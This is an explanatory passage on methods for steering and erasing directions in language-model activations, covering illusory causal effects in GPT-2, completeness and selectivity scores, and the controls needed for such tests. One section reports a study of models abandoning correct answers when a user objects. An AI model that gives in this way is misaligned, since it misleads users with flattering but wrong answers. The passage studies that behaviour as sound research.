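They also asked the model directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper, while shifting along a direction computed from a larger set of prompts. A shift of +100 raised the share of "realised" answers from 14 to 20 per cent, and a shift of −100 lowered it to 12, so the direction had a small effect on answers about the distinction itself. However, accuracy was close to chance throughout, and some prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake.

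### Giving in to a user's objections

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models factual questions and then expressed doubt with replies such as "Are you certain about that?". The direction is the average vector before the model abandons its answer minus the average before it keeps it, compared within the same question.

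They then erased the direction at every layer instead of shifting the vectors along it. The score in the table is the probability that the direction ranks a case of giving in above a case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns concern how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Score | Wrong switches before erasure (%) | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
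|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only erasing the direction with the highest score had a clear effect, preventing about a quarter of the wrong switches. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether the model uses its direction. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only three models, which also differ in size and family, and the interval for the smallest model includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Llama excludes such a reduction, but 13 per cent of Llama's answers got stuck in repetition both with and without the erasure.

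The rule also fails for other properties. The unpenalised probe of belief states was extremely accurate, but steering with it had no effect. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness steered well despite being a poor detector. A low score may still indicate that researchers have estimated a direction badly from too few examples.

### Four causes of failure

The failures so far have at least four different causes, and each calls for a different check.

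| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A poor direction | The unpenalised probe for birth years | Try the mean difference or a direction trained on swaps in the same vector |
| A wrong place | Shifting BERT's subject too late | Swap whole vectors between matching inputs at other layers and positions |
| A context that cannot express the property | Concept words with almost no probability | Measure their probability before the shift, and try other prompts |
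| An encoding the network does not read | The source language in SONAR | See whether the normal output depends on the property at all |

The last check should be done first because it needs no intervention. If changing the property in the input doesn't change the output, a shift has no effect to reproduce. The wagers in Gemma are probably an example. In such cases the network doesn't use the property for this output, though it may use it for others.

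If the output does depend on the property, replacing the entire hidden vector with the one from a matching input shows how much a shift in any direction could change the output at that place. If this swap turns "is" into "are" but a shift along the probe direction doesn't, the vector carries the information the later layers use, and the shift has the wrong direction or length.

If the swap fails too, a better probe at the same position won't help. The information may have moved to another position, or other words may hold copies of it, so the next step is to swap vectors at several positions at once.

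A good direction can seem to have no effect when the context rules out the property. After "The keys", a shift towards the singular can make "is" more likely than "are", because both words fit the sentence. After "The keys to the", neither verb fits, so the same shift has little probability to move between them. It helps to measure the ratio of the two probabilities as well as their sum, because the ratio can reveal an effect too small to appear in the text.

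## A shift that works through a pathway the model does not normally use

Shifting a hidden vector along a direction can change the output exactly as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction for the property. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes such a case in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model.

### Naming the right person

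GPT-2 has to continue sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". An earlier study led by Kevin Wang had traced most of this behavior to a few attention heads. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8, between the two groups, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

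Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name. As in the birth-year experiment, they replaced one hidden vector's coordinate along a unit vector v with that of another vector, here from a sentence that differs only in the order of the names. If v encodes the position, this should make GPT-2 attend to the wrong position and answer "John". They used distributed alignment search to train v to produce this effect.

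### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Suppose h has only two numbers. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the property, but the later layers don't use it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 for every real input. The network passes the property on by another route, so it doesn't use h for the task.

Real inputs then give (−1, 0) or (1, 0). Swapping the first number changes nothing that the later layers read, and swapping the second replaces 0 with 0. But suppose we swap the coordinate along v = (1, 1)/√2. The coordinates of the two vectors along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 v, which is (1, 1):

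(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens on real inputs, and the output changes. The two inputs differ in the first number, and the shift turns this difference into a change in the second, which affects the output. With v = (cos θ, sin θ), the second number becomes sin 2θ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. A method that rewards only the change in output will therefore favour a v that weights the two numbers equally.

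An MLP has plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, and a matrix reduces them to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the result, but the hidden vector can still vary along them with the order of the names.

### The test in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the hidden vector of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured GPT-2's preference for the right name as the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. This averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing it by 100 per cent would make the two names equally probable.

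| Swapped part | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden vector | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: trained direction without its unread part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: trained direction without its unread part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

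In the MLP, changing the vector along the trained direction nearly halved the preference, while swapping the whole vector slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the effect. That part had a length of about 0.65 and the remaining part about 0.75, close to the equal mix in the example.

The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. (For this direction, "unread" is only approximate and means unread by three of the heads that copy the name.) It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. It therefore seems to encode the position in a form that GPT-2 uses.

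### Is the extra pathway part of the mechanism?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object to calling such directions illusions. They point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, and that the measure of preference can exaggerate an effect. If a name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference for it halves but the answer stays the same.

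That objection has limited force here, because GPT-2 started with a strong preference. A reduction of 46.7 per cent lowers odds of 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial drop even if it rarely changes the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, intervening in the MLP changed 4 per cent of the answers and intervening in the residual stream changed about 70 per cent. The two groups therefore largely agree on where GPT-2 encodes the position.

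They disagree about the test that removes the unread part. Wu and colleagues apply it to the original paper's toy network, which turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a genuine direction. Removing its unread part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector has only 20 per cent of the original effect.

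The 20 per cent figure depends on using the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the swap requires, it has the full effect. But so does the misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, after the same treatment. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two here, and Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't decisive, though not for the reason they give.

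Geometry alone can't settle the matter either. In the two-number example, we could describe the same vectors by their coordinates along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Both coordinates track the property, and the later layers read their sum, which is always zero. On this description, the network has two encodings that cancel out, and the swap changes only one.

Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility for GPT-2 but think it unlikely. Their best evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction in its hidden vector and added the effect of the swap to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference even more than the direction in the real MLP did. Random weights can't contain encodings that GPT-2 learned for this task, so a swap can succeed without them.

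If the direction is part of the mechanism, the component that later layers read should differ between real inputs, and the model's normal output should depend on that difference. Swapping the whole vector should then change the output too. If it doesn't, two encodings might be cancelling each other out, but that explanation needs separate evidence, such as real inputs on which only one of them changes. The residual-stream direction passes these tests, but the MLP direction doesn't.

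The original paper also reports the effect for facts, such as making a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This evidence is weaker because, as Wu and colleagues object, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, whereas the experiment with names used new names, objects and sentence patterns for testing.

### How far the problem reaches ordinary shifts

A probe is trained to predict labels, so its training doesn't favor directions that affect the model's output. In the two-number example, the mean difference is (2, 0), and adding it to (−1, 0) correctly has no effect. A probe with a penalty on large weights would also ignore the second number, because it never varies. But later layers are nonlinear, and even an ordinary shift can create a combination of values that no real input produces.

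Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two classes:

- Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for all four vectors. The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which is enough to change the network's decision to A while all the other units stay at 0. The second B vector also changes class, but through a unit that class A normally uses. The shift is only as long as the distance between the class averages, so even a shift of moderate length can work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

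Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how common this is by adding artificial pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. With three of the four kinds of pathway, when directions trained on the output successfully switched between "he" and "she", they relied mainly on the added pathway in 81 to 100 per cent of cases. For subject–verb agreement, the figure ranged from under 1 to 76 per cent.

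Liu and Chen also shifted vectors in the unmodified models by up to five times the mean difference. To check whether the successful shifts depended on unusual activity in later layers, they reran each shifted input while keeping every later MLP unit within its range on normal inputs that led to the same output. A decision that depended on values outside that range would have lost much of its support. At most 0.2 per cent of the successful shifts depended strongly on such values.

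This suggests that ordinary shifts are much safer than directions trained on the output, but the check missed nearly all flips through artificial pathways when only the combination of values was unusual. It caught at most 2.6 per cent of these, compared with 80 to 94 per cent when individual units left their normal range. The check covered only MLP units at the last token, and the study didn't test ordinary probe directions. Probe directions may be riskier than the mean difference if they put large weights on coordinates that hardly vary, because a long shift takes those coordinates far outside their normal range.

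A shifted vector's distance from real vectors isn't a good substitute for the check. In the pronoun task, shifted vectors whose flips depended on an artificial pathway tended to lie closer to real vectors than those whose flips were genuine.

### Completeness and selectivity

Besides checking the output, an experimenter can check whether the shift changed the right information in the vector. The completeness and selectivity scores from the comparison on Llama-3 measure this. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues compute these scores with validation probes, which are trained on different sentences from those used to train the probes that guide the shift.

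Completeness, which measures how fully the target property changes, also applies to erasure. The ideal probability is then one half, which scores 1. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.4, and a probability of 0 or 1 scores 0.

Selectivity measures how little other properties change. It is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the validation probe's prediction to the largest possible change. If the probe's predicted probability that a nearby noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.63, selectivity is 1 − 0.27/0.9 = 0.7.

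Canby and colleagues shifted BERT's vector at the hidden verb and measured the effect on subject number and on the number of a nearby noun. The table gives last-layer results for each method at the strength that maximized reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (reversal with linear probes) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
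| One gradient step with a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Repeated gradient steps with a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (another linear erasure method) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method scored near 1 on both. Stronger interventions generally changed the target more fully but also disturbed the nearby noun's number more. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12.

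AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection used the same probes, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.33 comes from how each method used the probes' directions. Some of the gap may be a measurement artefact, because the validation probes were never trained on vectors without grammatical number and may give confident predictions for them even if erasure worked.

Although both scores come only from probes, we can use them to detect a suspicious flip. In the two-number example, a validation probe that relies on the first number would give (0, 1) a probability of one half, so the encoded property would have changed only halfway even though the output had changed completely.

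### What steering, erasure and trained subspaces establish

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of intervention to directions that distinguish correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA. Each kind of intervention supports a different conclusion.

They first added a probe direction to Qwen2-7B-Instruct's vectors at one layer, with strengths from −5 to 5. On 617 new questions, the error rate was 61 per cent at −5, 56 per cent without a shift and 52 per cent at 5. Shifts in random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and shifts perpendicular to the probe direction changed it by 0.3. The probe direction therefore influences the answers, but this doesn't show that the encoding is one-dimensional. For example, if later layers add up three numbers, changing any one of them can affect the result.

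Erasing the direction then reduced the probes' accuracy to chance in five models. This doesn't reveal the number of dimensions either, because removing a single direction can be enough to hide a property from linear probes. Cho and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy after erasure, not the models' answers, so the result shows that the probes need the direction to detect the property, but not that the models need it to answer.

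For the third intervention, Cho and colleagues trained subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions so that swapping a correct answer's coordinates in the subspace with an incorrect answer's would flip the prediction. The best subspaces had 1 to 5 dimensions, depending on the model, and the researchers conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect.

This is good evidence that a few dimensions are enough, but weaker evidence that the models use no others. In Qwen2-7B, the score fell only from 0.916 with three dimensions to 0.894 with 32. A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best three-dimensional one, so the decline may reflect the difficulty of training a larger subspace. Trained subspaces can also work through dormant pathways. When Makelov and colleagues trained a 100-dimensional subspace in GPT-2's MLP, it reduced the preference for the right name by 62 per cent, but this effect was misleading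 in the same way as the single direction's.

### Controls that make a flip informative

Shifting the vector by the same distance in random directions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model by that amount. An experiment needs several random directions, since any one may be unusually harmless, and it should report their side effects too, as Hao and Linzen did for a random subspace in BERT. Another check is to shift the vector both ways along the tested direction. In Qwen, the error rate rose with one sign and fell with the other, whereas simple damage would be expected to raise it both times.

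A flip through a dormant pathway can pass both controls. In the two-number example, swapping in the opposite direction turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which has the opposite effect on the output. In a vector with thousands of dimensions, few random directions would change the output as much.

Keeping the shift within the natural range of the coordinate along v helps, but it isn't enough. The vector (0, 1) is abnormal even though its coordinate along v, 1/√2, is normal. The experimenter should also check the activity of later units, as Liu and Chen did, and replace the whole vector with one from a matching input. If changing the vector only along v changes the output but replacing the whole vector doesn't, the flip probably depends on an unusual pathway.

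Checking that a shift leaves unrelated outputs unchanged requires tests in more than one context. For example, shifting the subject's number should not change the verb's tense or the rest of the sentence. Grant and colleagues extend their small network so that the same shift produces the intended class in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others. A test that used only the first kind of context would miss the unrelated class.

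Finally, erasure tests whether the normal output depends on the direction, provided the experimenter measures the output and not just a probe's accuracy. Even then, other copies of the information may keep the output the same, or the erasure itself may change it by activating a dormant pathway. In the two-number example, erasing the component of (−1, 0) along (1, 1)/√2 gives (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the number that the later layers read. Replacing the whole vector with the average over both classes, (0, 0), leaves that number and the output unchanged.
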